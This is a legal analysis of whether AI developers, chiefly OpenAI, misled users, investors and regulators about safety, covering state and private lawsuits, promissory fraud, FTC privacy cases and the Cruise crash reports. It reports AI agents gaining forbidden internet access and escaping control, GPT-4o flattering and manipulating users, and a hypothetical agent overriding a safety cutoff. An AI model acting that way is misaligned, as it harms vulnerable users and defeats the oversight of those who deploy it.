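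Florida's most serious allegations concern the release of GPT-4o, a later model, in 2024. Uthmeier alleges that OpenAI brought the launch forward to the day before a Google release and gave safety staff one week for tests that should have taken months. He says chief executive Sam Altman personally overruled staff who asked for more time. An employee told the press that the company had planned the launch party before it knew whether the model was safe. OpenAI's preparedness team, which assesses catastrophic risks, later admitted that the process was "squeezed".

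If Altman did overrule a warning that GPT-4o could harm vulnerable users, that would be strong evidence of recklessness. To prove deceit, the state would need to identify a statement about the testing that Altman or someone else at OpenAI knew was false. It would also help to know what the staff wanted to test, because the preparedness team looks for dangers such as help with weapons. A shortened weapons test would be weak evidence that executives knew the chatbot could encourage a teenager's self-harm.

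### Problems with the Florida fraud count

In his count of fraudulent misrepresentation, Uthmeier alleges that OpenAI "has known, or should have known" that ChatGPT was unsafe for teenagers. "Should have known" describes negligence, which is not fraud under *Derry v Peek*. The full phrase fits much better with Florida's consumer protection statute, which defines a willful violation in almost the same words, so the state could collect civil penalties without proving that OpenAI lied.

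Uthmeier accuses Altman of a long pattern of deception but brings the fraud count only against OpenAI. The counts against Altman include negligence, gross negligence and defective design. Those counts focus on how OpenAI built, tested and sold ChatGPT, and may be easier to prove against him than a claim that he lied about teenagers.

Florida Attorney General Uthmeier asks for punitive damages at the end of the complaint, but in the counts for gross negligence and defective design he only reserves the right to seek them. The caution makes sense because Florida requires a plaintiff to show evidence before seeking punitive damages. OpenAI could ask the court to strike the request as premature, and the state would then have to show what evidence it has besides press reports, which would be an early test of the case.

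Uthmeier has also publicly accused OpenAI of suppressing internal safety warnings, but his complaint better supports the claim that executives overrode them. Overriding a warning can be reckless, but suppressing one would be closer to deceit, especially if managers destroyed a report or ordered employees not to mention it.

### Sworn testimony from *Musk v. OpenAI*

Some of the statements in the Florida complaint come from sworn testimony. Elon Musk, an early backer of OpenAI, sued over its change from a nonprofit to a for-profit business, and the case went to trial in spring 2026. Tasha McCauley, a former director, testified that by November 2023 Altman had created a "toxic culture of lying" that others at the company copied. She said the board had little confidence that it was getting honest information.

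OpenAI's former chief scientist, Ilya Sutskever, sent the directors memos shortly before they fired Altman that month. Sutskever wrote that Altman showed "a consistent pattern of lying", according to the transcript of Sutskever's deposition, an interview under oath before trial. Uthmeier says Sutskever also described how Altman had deceived executives and directors about safety procedures. Altman returned as chief executive within days. He has since described himself as "an honest and trustworthy business person", and at the trial he denied betraying Musk.

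According to an investigation by The New Yorker, Altman assured the board in December 2022 that a safety panel had approved features of GPT-4, but the directors asked for proof and learned that the panel had not approved some of them. The following year, Altman allegedly said that OpenAI's lawyers had excused another model from a safety review. The company's general counsel replied that he was "confused where sam got that impression".

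That message is valuable because someone wrote it at the time, before any lawsuit over the model. It is consistent with either a lie or a misunderstanding between busy executives. Sworn testimony is better evidence than an anonymous interview, since a witness has to answer the other side's questions and risks prosecution for lying. But McCauley gave her opinion of Altman's character as well as facts, and she was on the board that fired him.

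An injured user would also face the problem that these witnesses described lies to directors and executives, not to the public. Under *State Farm*, a jury may not punish a company for having an unsavory chief executive. The accounts of skipped reviews would be far more useful if OpenAI had told customers that every model passed those reviews. They could also help show that an officer of the company himself knew reviews had been skipped, so a plaintiff would not need to trace that knowledge up from junior staff.

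The dispute between Musk and OpenAI was about the company's nonprofit mission. Its outcome could not decide whether OpenAI misled ChatGPT's users about safety.

### Eight more states

On October 14, 2026, Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia filed separate suits against OpenAI under their consumer protection laws. The suits combine the complaints about teenagers with those about escaped agents, according to Associated Press' *States sue OpenAI, saying it gives life to 'cyberhacking agents'* (2026). The states say OpenAI misled people into thinking ChatGPT undergoes adequate safety testing while the company undermined safety for profit. Uthmeier had made the same accusation in nearly the same words four months earlier.

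Nine states making the same accusation may put pressure on OpenAI to settle, but their number doesn't make the accusation more likely to be true unless some of them have new evidence. Iowa's attorney general, Brenna Bird, said that OpenAI was "lying to Iowans", but this is a prosecutor's view, and a court would give it no weight as proof.

OpenAI replied that it had built protections for children into ChatGPT and would keep improving it. It said that its review of misaligned models had found nothing close to the July incident. In August it had introduced a version of ChatGPT for teenagers with stronger protections around subjects such as suicide. The Associated Press notes that all the incidents in the suits may date from before that release. The states doubt that the new version is safer, and the watchdog group Common Sense Media found that some of its protections did not work as intended.

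OpenAI could use the new version at trial to show that it responded to the problem, but a plaintiff might ask why protections that were possible in August 2026 were missing a year earlier.

### Private suits and punitive damages

The private suits are more likely to test the deceit factor than most of the state cases. Each of them concerns an injured person, and those coordinated in California seek punitive damages. MLex's *OpenAI, Sam Altman face 7 new suits in CA state courts* (2025) describes seven filed together in November 2025. The plaintiffs alleged that OpenAI knowingly released GPT-4o too early, despite internal warnings that it was "dangerously sycophantic and psychologically manipulative". (A sycophantic chatbot flatters its users and agrees with them too readily.)

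These alleged warnings would help a user harmed by ChatGPT much more than the evidence about Hugging Face would. They concern the same danger that allegedly caused the injury, so a court would probably find the connection that *State Farm* requires. But MLex was summarizing a press release from the plaintiffs' lawyers, and the strength of the claim depends on who gave the warnings, how they were worded, and who read them.

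Plaintiffs' lawyers do not always accuse OpenAI of fraud. Tech Justice Law Project's *Michael Lines v. OpenAI Complaint* (2026) lists claims for defective design, failure to warn, negligence and unfair competition. Without a fraud claim, Lines does not have to prove that he believed a particular false statement. He could still ask a California jury for punitive damages by showing malice, and his lawyers could use any proof of deceit they found to argue for a larger award.

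Adam Raine, a 16-year-old, died by suicide in 2025 after long conversations with ChatGPT. His family brought one of the best-known suits, alleging that the chatbot encouraged him and helped him plan his death. OpenAI denied that it caused the death and said ChatGPT had urged him more than 100 times to seek help.

The chat logs can show which account of the conversations is more accurate. In another case, Allan Brooks became convinced over several weeks that he had made a world-changing mathematical discovery. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, studied the logs and found that ChatGPT had agreed with Brooks in 86 percent of its messages and flattered him in 91 percent. Figures like these are strong evidence of what the product did but much weaker evidence of what OpenAI knew beforehand, since possibly nobody at the company read the conversation as it happened.

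In April 2025, OpenAI admitted that a version of GPT-4o had given responses that were "overly supportive but disingenuous". Users hurt after that could cite the admission to argue that OpenAI already knew about the flattery, but users hurt earlier would need older documents to show this. OpenAI would answer that it had publicly acknowledged the fault and was fixing it.

In some suits the victim is a bystander. Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Accused of Pushing Stalker's Delusion Through ChatGPT* describes a woman whose stalker allegedly used GPT-4o to produce fake clinical reports about her and sent them to her family and clients. OpenAI said it had suspended the relevant accounts and was improving how ChatGPT responds to signs of distress. The woman could not easily argue that a false assurance of safety had injured her, because the stalker would probably have used the chatbot whatever OpenAI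 had said. She could argue instead that OpenAI knew GPT-4o reinforced delusions and did too little about it.

### Character.AI and Meta

Character.AI lets users talk to chatbots that play fictional characters. Megan Garcia sued the company in Florida in 2024 after her 14-year-old son, Sewell Setzer, died by suicide. She alleged that it had offered the app to children even though its founders knew the risks. The founders had worked at Google, which had reportedly refused to release a similar chatbot because it did not meet Google's safety standards. Character.AI said it took safety very seriously, and it later barred users under 18 from open-ended conversations.

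In May 2025 Judge Anne Conway let most of Garcia's claims proceed. At that stage of the case, she rejected Character.AI's argument that the First Amendment protected its chatbot's output. The ruling makes it easier for other families to get past a motion to dismiss. It does not establish that Character.AI lied, because a judge deciding such a motion assumes that the plaintiff's allegations are true. The parties agreed to settle in January 2026, so no jury considered what the founders had known.

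The evidence about Meta's chatbots comes from an internal document, reported by Reuters in August 2025, that set out what the chatbots were allowed to say. Meta's legal, policy and engineering staff had approved the rules, which permitted romantic or sensual conversations with children. Meta confirmed that the document was genuine, said the passages allowing such conversations were mistaken and inconsistent with its policies, and removed them.

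Such a document clearly reflects company policy, and the people who approved it may have been senior enough to count as managing agents under California law. But it shows only what Meta permitted. To prove deceit, a plaintiff would have to compare it with a specific public statement, such as a promise that the chatbots were suitable for teenagers, and show that the people behind that statement knew the document's rules. Without that link, the document is better evidence of disregard for children's safety than of deceit.

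### Grading the allegations

The allegations against these developers rest on four kinds of support. The strongest is a company's own document or public admission, followed by sworn testimony, and then by press reports based on people who were not under oath. The weakest is an assertion that appears only in a complaint. Even a documented fact may not show wrongdoing.

| Allegation | Grade | Basis | What it would help to prove |
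|---|---|---|---|
| An OpenAI team saw agents get forbidden internet access weeks before the attack | Documented | OpenAI's August account | Negligence or recklessness; deceit if the authors of later assurances knew |
| OpenAI tested the models with fewer safeguards than it uses in released products | Documented | OpenAI's August account | Recklessness |
| Meta's rules let chatbots have sensual conversations with children | Documented | Internal document that Meta confirmed | Disregard for safety |
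| Altman misled OpenAI's directors | Sworn, by people who fell out with him | McCauley's testimony and Sutskever's deposition | An officer's knowledge, if the lies concerned safety |
| OpenAI cut GPT-4o's safety tests to a week | Reported | Employees' accounts to the press | Recklessness |
| OpenAI lost control of agents more than 80 times | Pleaded, as an admission to investigators | Bonta's complaint | A half-truth, if OpenAI implied that its public list was complete |
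| Staff warned before release that GPT-4o was manipulative | Pleaded | Private complaints | Malice, and deceit if OpenAI then denied the danger |
| OpenAI knew its assurances about testing were false when it made them | Pleaded | Bonta's complaint | Deceit |
| OpenAI knew ChatGPT was unsafe for teenagers when it said otherwise | Pleaded, with "should have known" as an alternative | Uthmeier's complaint | Deceit |

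The documented facts mostly support a case for negligence or recklessness. The allegations that would establish deceit have the least evidence, because they depend on what particular people believed when they approved a public statement. The best evidence for or against deceit would be drafts of the safety claims, and messages between the staff who wrote the claims and the staff who ran the tests.

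## When is a broken safety commitment a deceit?

Most of the allegations against OpenAI concern what it said about its products and tests as they were at the time. Developers also make promises, for example to publish a safety report with every model or to stop training a model that becomes too dangerous, and several have missed or changed them. Breaking a promise is not fraud, but making one implies an intention to keep it, so a developer lies if it has no such intention when making the promise.

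### Promises nobody meant to keep

Under section 530 of the Restatement (Second) of Torts, a statement of intention is fraudulent if the speaker does not have that intention. When the statement is a promise, lawyers call this promissory fraud. The speaker must lack the intention when making the promise, so a company that promises sincerely and later changes its mind has not committed promissory fraud.

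Maine's highest court adopted this rule in 2019, according to the American Law Institute's *State Supreme Courts Adopt Torts 2d Provisions* (2019). The general manager of a car dealership had agreed to buy out his father and stepmother, who had bought the business with him. They later declared the agreements over, and a jury found that they had never meant to keep them. The couple relied on a 1931 decision that a broken promise could not be deceit even if the speaker had planned to break it, but the court overruled it.

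Some courts are more reluctant to treat an insincere promise as fraud. Commercial Division Blog's *Fraud Claim Cannot be Based on Alleged Intention Not to Perform Contract* (2019) describes a New York trial judge who dismissed a claim that the defendant had misrepresented its intention to perform a contract. That ruling may matter less for public safety pledges, which are usually not contracts.

California recognizes promissory fraud, and whether a plaintiff can get punitive damages at all can depend on that claim, since a breach of contract alone is not enough. Madnick and Ghoorchian (2026), in *The promise is the lie*, call punitive damages the main attraction of the claim.

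### How courts infer intent

A plaintiff can use circumstantial evidence to prove that a promise was insincere, but the company's breaking it is not enough. In a 1946 California case, a borrower took money for one purpose and did not use it for that purpose. The court held that this alone did not show what the borrower had intended at the start.

Madnick and Ghoorchian advise lawyers to look for facts that were inconsistent with the promise when the defendant made it, such as a conflicting plan or a known inability to perform. In *Tenzer v. Superscope* (1985), a company's chairman promised a board member a 10 percent fee for finding a buyer for its headquarters. The board member alleged that the chairman secretly intended to prevent payment, knowing that directors he controlled would block it. The Supreme Court of California reversed a ruling that had ended the case without a trial. In *Lazar*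 (1996), an employer promised a recruit a secure job and large raises while it was planning a merger that would eliminate the job. It also had a policy of limiting raises to 2 or 3 percent.

Later conduct can also be evidence of deceit. In a Texas case summarized in LexPlug's *Spoljaric v. Percival Tours, Inc*, a manager made a promise so that two executives would not leave, then delayed for eight months with false excuses about lawyers while secretly drafting a different plan. The court held that a jury could infer from these facts that the manager had never meant to keep the promise.

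Suppose a developer promises to hire fifty safety researchers. If its board had frozen hiring the week before, the case would resemble *Lazar*. If the developer hired twenty and then ran short of money, the promise was probably sincere.

Many developers may have fallen somewhere in between, intending to keep a promise only as long as their competitors did the same. If a developer announced the promise without that condition, it misled people about how firm the promise was. But a court might decide that nobody reasonably understood a voluntary promise as unconditional. A plaintiff would therefore want evidence that the developer had already decided when it would drop the promise and chose not to disclose this.

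### Greg Brockman's notes

In Musk's suit against OpenAI, a judge has considered whether an AI developer's leaders made insincere promises. Musk gave OpenAI about $38 million. He alleged that in late 2017 and early 2018 Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, two of his co-founders, assured him that OpenAI would remain a nonprofit while they secretly planned to turn it into a for-profit company.

Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers refused in January 2026 to dismiss the fraud claim before trial. Her order, reproduced in FindLaw's *Musk v. Altman*, quotes Brockman's private notes from November 2017. He wrote that they could not say they were committed to the nonprofit, because "if three months later we're doing b-corp then it was a lie". (A b-corp is a for-profit company with a stated public purpose.) He also predicted that Musk would correctly say "we weren't honest with him". Gonzalez Rogers thought a jury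 could read the notes as evidence of intent to deceive.

The notes can also be read in Brockman's favor, as showing that he was trying not to make a promise he might break. Days later he wrote that "maybe we should flip to a for profit", which suggests that he had not decided. In January 2018 he told Musk only that OpenAI would try its best to remain a nonprofit, and OpenAI did not announce a for-profit subsidiary until March 2019. Musk also testified that he had begun to suspect in 2017 that he was being swindled. That makes it harder to show that he relied on the assurances, although he kept paying OpenAI's rent until 2020.

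According to the order on FindLaw, OpenAI argued that the assurances were not false statements of fact and that Musk had given most of the money before he received them. No jury decided whether the promises were sincere. In April 2026 Musk asked the judge to dismiss his fraud claims, saying this would streamline the case (The Standard's *US judge dismisses Musk's fraud claims in OpenAI case at his request*). Fortune (2026) reported that the jury then found he had brought his remaining claims too late.

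The January order is still useful to other plaintiffs because it shows that a founder's private doubts, written down at the time of a public or private assurance, can be enough to send a promissory fraud claim to a jury.

### Four kinds of broken commitment

Suppose a developer promises that an outside laboratory will test every model before release. It could fail to keep that promise in several ways.

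| What the developer did | Example | Is it deceit? |
|---|---|---|
| Never meant to keep the promise | Managers had already decided to cancel the laboratory's contract when they made the promise | Yes |
| Quietly stopped, but kept advertising the promise | The tests end in March, and the promise is still on the website in September | Yes, if the people responsible for the website knew |
| Openly revised the promise | The developer announces that it will use outside testers only for its most powerful models | Usually not |
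| Kept the promise late or in part | The laboratory finishes three weeks after the release | Usually not, unless the developer claimed that the tests were complete |

If a developer promises on its website to run safety tests, then quietly stops them and leaves the promise up, the promise becomes a false statement about the present, because customers who read it afterward will assume that the tests are still going on. A plaintiff suing for fraud would still face the problem of divided knowledge, since the employee who maintains the website may not know that a manager ended the tests.

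### Privacy promises and the Federal Trade Commission

Consumer-protection law can apply to an abandoned promise without proof of intent. Section 5 of the Federal Trade Commission Act prohibits unfair or deceptive business practices. To prove deception, the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the main federal consumer-protection agency, has to show that a claim was likely to mislead reasonable consumers about something that mattered to their decisions.

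The FTC developed this approach in privacy cases. Toysmart, an online toy store, promised never to share its customers' personal information. When it failed in 2000, it offered its customer list for sale, and the FTC sued it for deception. Toysmart may well have been sincere when it made the promise, but the FTC did not have to prove that it was insincere.

Gateway Learning, which sold the Hooked on Phonics reading program, told customers that it would not rent out their information without consent. It then rented the information to marketers while the promise was still on its website. Later it rewrote its privacy policy to allow the rentals and applied the new terms to existing customers. In 2004 it settled FTC charges over the rentals and the retroactive policy change, and gave up the $4,608 it had earned. The second charge matters for AI developers that revise their commitments, because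 a new policy may not release a company from its promises to existing customers.

Penalties can be much larger when a company breaks its promises again. In 2011 Facebook settled FTC charges that it had told users they could keep information private and then repeatedly shared it. Facebook paid no civil penalty, because the FTC generally cannot collect one for a first deceptive practice. In 2019 Facebook agreed to pay $5 billion after the FTC accused it of violating the 2011 settlement order.

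An AI developer that advertised outside tests after ending them could face the same kind of case. Other safety commitments are further from what the FTC usually enforces. A privacy promise concerns the customer's own data, whereas a promise to spend more on research may not affect anyone's decision to subscribe to a chatbot. An injured person who wanted punitive damages would still have to sue under state law and prove what the company knew or intended.

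### What the White House study measured

In 2023 the White House obtained eight voluntary commitments from leading AI companies and presented them as steps toward safety, security and trust. The commitments described what the companies intended to do until regulation took over, so a company that signed without that intention could in principle have committed promissory fraud. Rost (2026) compared six ways of governing AI in *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* and considered voluntary commitments the weakest in design.

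*Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) examined how far 16 companies had kept the commitments they signed. Seven had signed in July 2023, eight more that September, and Apple in July 2024. The researchers divided the commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators, such as whether a company paid outsiders for reporting flaws. Two researchers scored every company separately and agreed about 76 percent of the time. The whole team settled the disagreements. A company got a point only if its own publications up to the end of 2024 showed it had done what the indicator required.

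| Company | Share of the 30 indicators met |
|---|---|
| OpenAI | 83% |
| Anthropic | 80% |
| Google | 77% |
| Microsoft | 73% |
| Amazon, Meta | 67% |
| IBM | 53% |
| Nvidia, Salesforce | 50% |
| Cohere | 43% |
| Palantir | 37% or 47% |
| Scale AI | 37% or 40% |
| Adobe, Inflection, Stability AI | 37% |
| Apple | 13% |

The average was 53 percent. Results also varied widely between commitments.

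| Commitment | Average score |
|---|---|
| Marking AI-generated audio and images | 92% |
| Public reporting on models | 64% |
| Research on risks to society | 55% |
| Sharing information about risks | 53% |
| Red-teaming (attacking a model to find its faults) | 35% |
| Helping with society's greatest challenges | 35% |
| Rewarding outsiders who report flaws | 34% |
| Protecting model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) | 17% or 23% |

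The study gives Palantir and Scale AI two scores each. The difference matters most for model weights, where Palantir received zero on one and full marks on the other.

A low score is not evidence that a company broke its word, because the companies had promised to publish information under only one of the eight commitments and had good reason to keep some security measures secret. High scores can also mislead. Many companies received full scores for marking audio and images because they made no models that produced either. Meta got a point for protecting children because it worked with child-safety groups, although encryption on its platforms prevented it from detecting some abuse. The score also did not reflect Meta's internal rules allowing chatbots to have sensual conversations with children, which came to light after the scoring period. The researchers would not have counted a leaked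 document anyway.

So the scores measure what companies chose to disclose and are almost no evidence of sincerity. The companies' own accounts of their compliance are more useful to a plaintiff. Salesforce, for example, credited itself with rewarding people who reported security flaws, but did not specify that the program covered its AI systems. Anthropic publishes a page that lists its commitments beside the steps it has taken, a practice Wang and colleagues recommend to other developers. Such a page helps the public, but each entry is also a statement of fact that a plaintiff could check against the company's records, without having to reconstruct what its leaders intended in 2023.

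### OpenAI's fifth of its computing power

In July 2023 OpenAI created a team called Superalignment to work out how people could control AI systems smarter than themselves. It said it would dedicate "20% of the compute we've secured to date" (compute means computing power) to this work over the next four years. It disbanded the team less than a year later.

*OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power* (Kahn, 2024) cites six anonymous people familiar with the team's work, who said the team never received anything close to that share. They said managers routinely refused its requests for extra chips, and that chief technology officer Mira Murati was among those involved in the decisions. Tech Brew reported that The New Yorker later put the team's share at 1 to 2 percent, on OpenAI's oldest hardware.

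OpenAI did not respond to Kahn's questions. Jan Leike, who had helped lead the team, resigned and complained that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products". Altman and Brockman then wrote that the company needed to keep raising the standard of its safety work, and described an approach based more on testing models in development than on theory. That may explain why OpenAI lost interest in the team, but not why the team didn't get the chips it had been promised.

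The wording lets OpenAI argue that it has not broken the pledge. One of Kahn's sources said nobody had told the team whether the promise meant 20 percent every year, 5 percent a year for four years, or most of it in the final year. The four years do not end until July 2027, and OpenAI could try to count safety research by other teams. On the available evidence, though, OpenAI appears to have quietly abandoned the pledge within months.

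It is harder to say whether OpenAI meant the pledge at the start. Most of the sources said the shortage grew worse after the board's failed attempt to remove Altman in November 2023, which would fit a sincere promise that later lost support. One said the problems had existed from the beginning, which is closer to *Tenzer*, because the leaders who made the promise also controlled the chips. A budget that predated the announcement and left no room for the team would be strong evidence of deceit, as would a message describing the 20 percent as a way to attract recruits.

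The most natural plaintiff would be a researcher who gave up another job to join the team, since the facts would roughly match those in *Lazar*. A ChatGPT user would struggle to show that the missing chips caused an injury or that the pledge influenced anything the user did.

### Google and xAI: late reports

Google released an experimental version of its Gemini 2.5 Pro model in March 2025 without a safety report. It published a short report about three weeks later, and some outside experts criticized it for lacking detail. Google said that the first release was experimental and that it had already tested the model for safety.

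Google had promised the White House that it would report publicly on its models' abilities, limits and safety tests, but the commitments included no deadline, so its late report still kept the promise, though arguably only in part. Calling the model "experimental" is a fairly weak excuse for the delay, because the public was already using it. Even so, the delay would amount to deceit only if Google had misled people. Its records might show, for example, that it had not finished the tests when it said it had, or that managers held back the report to hide a bad result.

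xAI, Musk's AI company, was one of 16 companies that signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments at a summit in Seoul in May 2024. The signatories agreed to publish safety frameworks before the next summit, in Paris in February 2025. xAI published a draft that month, but it applied only to future models. The company said it would release a revised version within three months. It missed that date, and the Midas Project, a watchdog group, pointed out that it had done so without any public acknowledgment. xAI published a finished framework in August.

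A company's self-imposed deadline is unusually easy to check, but missing it by three months suggests poor planning more than fraud. Fraud would seem more likely if xAI's records showed that in February nobody was working on the revision or intended to. False excuses to a government that asked about the delay would also help prove deceit, as the manager's excuses about lawyers did in *Spoljaric*.

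### Anthropic's revised policy

Anthropic, the developer of Claude, published its Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023, promising to pause training more powerful models if it did not have adequate safety measures ready. It has revised the policy several times. In May 2025, about a week before it first applied a stricter level of security to a model, it narrowed the range of insiders that this level had to guard against. In February 2026, it dropped its commitment to pause even if other developers did not. It explained that pausing alone would not necessarily make the world safer.

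Anthropic published these changes, so people who read the new policy were not misled about them. Publication doesn't show whether the company was honest before the changes. The promise to pause helped its reputation for more than two years, and employees, customers and lawmakers may have relied on it. The May 2025 change also came just as the old wording was about to become inconvenient.

To prove deceit, a plaintiff would need evidence that Anthropic's leaders kept advertising the promise to pause after privately deciding that they would never pause alone. If messages from 2023 showed that they had always meant the promise to depend on competitors, that would raise the question of whether they had hidden this condition. Anthropic could answer that later versions of its policy warned that it might lower its safeguards if a competitor moved ahead without such safeguards. A court would then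 have to decide whether people who heard about the promise would have known about the warning.

### Conduct that suggests good faith

Keeping an expensive promise is good evidence that a company meant it. In September 2026 OpenAI shelved the release of GPT-6.1 Astra. Reuters reported that its safety chief, Saachi Jain, said the model had fallen short of the company's standards in alignment tests, which check whether a model behaves as its developers intend. OpenAI had a finished model and strong competitors, so it presumably gave up revenue. If a plaintiff alleged that OpenAI's promise to test models before release was insincere, the decision to shelve Astra would be one of the company's best replies.

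OpenAI also said it had paused AI training for two weeks after the attack on Hugging Face, according to Fortune's *OpenAI* page. That is weaker evidence, because the company was by then under heavy public pressure. In *Gore*, BMW likewise changed its disclosure policy only after losing at trial.

Good conduct in 2026 is weak evidence of what OpenAI intended in 2023, when different people held some of the senior posts. It is also more relevant to some promises than others. Shelving a model supports OpenAI's claim that it takes its release tests seriously, but does not help explain what happened to the computing power OpenAI promised the Superalignment team.

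## What if a regulator was misled?

Developers also make safety claims to governments, in mandatory reports, replies to subpoenas and meetings with officials. Misleading a regulator can make a company look much worse to a jury, but a lie to a regulator is often harder to connect to the plaintiff's injury than a lie to a customer is. Federal law blocks some private suits over lies to federal agencies. A developer could also cite the low maximum penalties in new state AI laws as a reason to reduce a punitive award.

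### How deceiving an authority can increase an award

A regulator can order a recall or suspend a permit, so a company that hides a danger from it weakens everyone's protection, including that of people who never read the company's claims. The deception also helps prove that the company knew of the danger, because employees who leave a particular fault out of an official report have usually noticed it.

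In the Roundup litigation, the Pilliods had evidence that Monsanto kept an expert's reports from the EPA. Hardeman did not prove concealment, which was one reason the court reduced his punitive award.

The harm must still result from the deceit. Suppose the developer in the boiler example had also told a state inspector that its agent never overrides a carbon monoxide cutoff. If the inspector would otherwise have kept the agent out of apartment buildings, the lie contributed to the guest's injury, even though neither she nor the manager heard it. To prove this, she would need the inspector's testimony or a rule that required the inspector to refuse. A lie told only after the gas had injured her could not have caused the injury. Judge Bloom used the same reasoning about Tesla's handling of crash data in *Benavides*.

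### Cruise's incomplete crash reports

On the night of October 2, 2023, a hit-and-run driver in San Francisco struck a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a driverless car owned by Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors. The car ran her over and stopped, but it did not detect that she was underneath. It then tried to pull over and dragged her about 20 feet, at up to 7 miles per hour.

By the next morning, Cruise's leaders had discussed the dragging and more than 100 employees knew about it, according to a law firm's review that Cruise commissioned and published. Employees briefed the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) that morning without mentioning the dragging. They tried to show a video of the whole crash, but technical problems kept the relevant part from playing.

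That afternoon Cruise filed a report that was supposed to cover "pre-crash, crash, and post-crash details". It left out the dragging, as did a second report on October 11. Cruise first described the dragging in a report on November 3, according to NHTSA's *Consent Order*.

Cruise had some evidence of good faith. It gave NHTSA the full video before filing the first report, which it would have been unlikely to do if it wanted to hide the dragging. The law firm Quinn Emanuel interviewed 88 employees and contractors and concluded that the evidence did not establish an intent to mislead regulators. Cruise's staff had planned to let the "video speak for itself" and expected officials to ask questions. The firm blamed poor leadership and a fixation on correcting news reports that Cruise's car had caused the first collision.

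In November 2024, however, Cruise accepted responsibility for a criminal charge of giving NHTSA a false record with intent to impede, obstruct or influence its investigation. *Cruise Admits To Submitting A False Report To Influence A Federal Investigation* (U.S. Attorney's Office, Northern District of California) describes a deferred prosecution agreement that lets prosecutors pursue the charge if Cruise breaks its terms within three years. A court would probably give this admission more weight than a review the company had paid for. But a company may accept such an agreement partly to avoid the risk of a trial, so the admission is weaker evidence than a jury's verdict.

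Cruise also dealt with the California Public Utilities Commission, which licenses driverless taxi services. According to the commission's *Joint Assigned Commissioner’s and Assigned Administrative Law Judge’s Ruling* (2023), a Cruise employee told the commission by phone on October 3 that the car had stopped immediately on impact. The commission did not receive the full video until October 19. Five days later, Cruise wrote in a blog post that it had "proactively shared information" with regulators, including the full video. The ruling called that claim misleading and noted that a company can break the rule against misleading the commission without intending to.

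| Who received the money | Amount | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| California Public Utilities Commission | $112,500 | Withholding information for 15 days |
| NHTSA | $1.5 million | Two reports that omitted the dragging |
| Federal government, in the criminal case | $500,000 | A false record intended to influence an investigation |
| The injured pedestrian | Reportedly $8 million to $12 million | Settlement |

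The commission imposed the maximum fine it could, $7,500 a day, according to Carrier Management (2024). The three public penalties totaled about $2.1 million, and the pedestrian's settlement, reported in SFist's *Feds Issue Consent Order to Cruise* (2024), was several times that amount.

If she had gone to trial, she would have struggled to use the reports to establish the deceit factor, because Cruise filed them after its car had injured her. If another Cruise car had dragged someone on October 20, that person would have had a better argument. California's Department of Motor Vehicles suspended Cruise's driverless permits on October 24, partly because the company had not disclosed at an October 3 meeting that its car had dragged the first victim. A full account at that meeting might have taken the cars off the road before October 20.

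### Fraud on a federal agency

A person injured after a company misled a federal agency faces a further obstacle, preemption, in which federal law displaces state law. The main case is the U.S. Supreme Court's *Buckman Co. v. Plaintiffs' Legal Committee* (2001). The manufacturer AcroMed had twice failed to get the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) to clear a bone-screw device for use in the spine. With help from Buckman, a consulting company, it then split the device into two components and sought clearance to sell them for use in arms and legs. The FDA cleared them in 1986.

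Patients with the screws in their spines sued Buckman, alleging that it had lied to the FDA about the intended use and that the agency would not have cleared the screws otherwise. The Supreme Court held that federal law preempted these claims. Chief Justice Rehnquist wrote that the FDA has its own powers to investigate and punish fraud, and needs flexibility in using them. He reasoned that if juries in 50 states could also punish companies for misleading the agency, some companies might not seek approval for useful devices, and others might send the FDA large amounts of information it did not want.

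Despite *Buckman*, a company that misled an agency can still face some suits. Rehnquist distinguished *Silkwood v. Kerr-McGee* (1984), in which the Court had refused to let federal nuclear law bar punitive damages against a plutonium producer. The claim in that case rested on the producer's ordinary duty of care to an employee. An injured AI user would therefore do better to sue over the dangerous product and use the false report as evidence of what the developer knew.

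Even that approach can fail if state law allows punitive damages only when the plaintiff proves the fraud. New Jersey generally bars punitive damages over a drug the FDA has approved, unless the manufacturer knowingly withheld or misrepresented required information. In *McDarby v. Merck* (2008), a suit over the painkiller Vioxx, a New Jersey appeals court held that federal law preempted this exception under *Buckman* and threw out the punitive damages.

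*Buckman* might not bar a plaintiff's claim if the agency itself had already found fraud. Justice Stevens, joined by Justice Thomas, wrote separately that the case would have been different if the FDA had found fraud and taken the screws off the market. On that view, an admission like Cruise's would help a plaintiff, because a jury would not have to guess how the agency saw the matter. The majority did not adopt this exception.

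*Buckman* should matter less when a developer misleads a state. The Court stressed that a company's dealings with the FDA are inherently federal, which is not true of a report that California law requires. The federal government also has no approval system for AI models comparable to the FDA's. If Congress created one and gave the agency running it power to punish false statements, developers would cite *Buckman*.

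### Lobbying and the right to petition

The First Amendment protects the right to petition the government. Under the *Noerr-Pennington* doctrine, named for two 1960s Supreme Court decisions, courts generally refuse to hold a company liable for trying to persuade lawmakers or officials. The doctrine began in antitrust law, but many courts now apply it to other claims. A developer could invoke it if a plaintiff sought punitive damages because the developer had exaggerated its safety record while lobbying against a bill.

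The protection is weaker when officials are deciding a particular case on its facts. In the racketeering case against Philip Morris, the D.C. Circuit wrote that neither the doctrine nor the First Amendment protects petitions based on fraud or deliberate misrepresentation. A mandatory crash report is also hard to call a petition, since the company is answering the government, not asking it for anything.

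Section 47 of California's Civil Code protects statements made in official proceedings from most tort claims, even if the speaker lied. A plaintiff may still be able to use such a statement as evidence of the company's intent in a claim about something else, such as a defective product.

### What the AI laws prohibit

California's SB 53 forbids developers of the most advanced models from making "materially false or misleading" statements about catastrophic risk or how they manage it. Large developers (those with more than $500 million in annual revenue) also may not mislead anyone about their compliance with their own safety frameworks. According to DLA Piper (2025), the ban does not apply to a statement that was "made in good faith and was reasonable under the circumstances".

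A developer can break SB 53 by making an unreasonable claim, even if it sincerely believes the claim. That is close to a negligence standard, so a penalty under SB 53 would not by itself prove deceit.

The penalty section, reproduced in Counsel Stack's *California § 22757.15* (2025), makes large developers liable for up to $1 million per violation, and only the state's Attorney General can sue for the penalty. It sets no penalty for smaller developers, although the ban on false statements about catastrophic risk also covers them.

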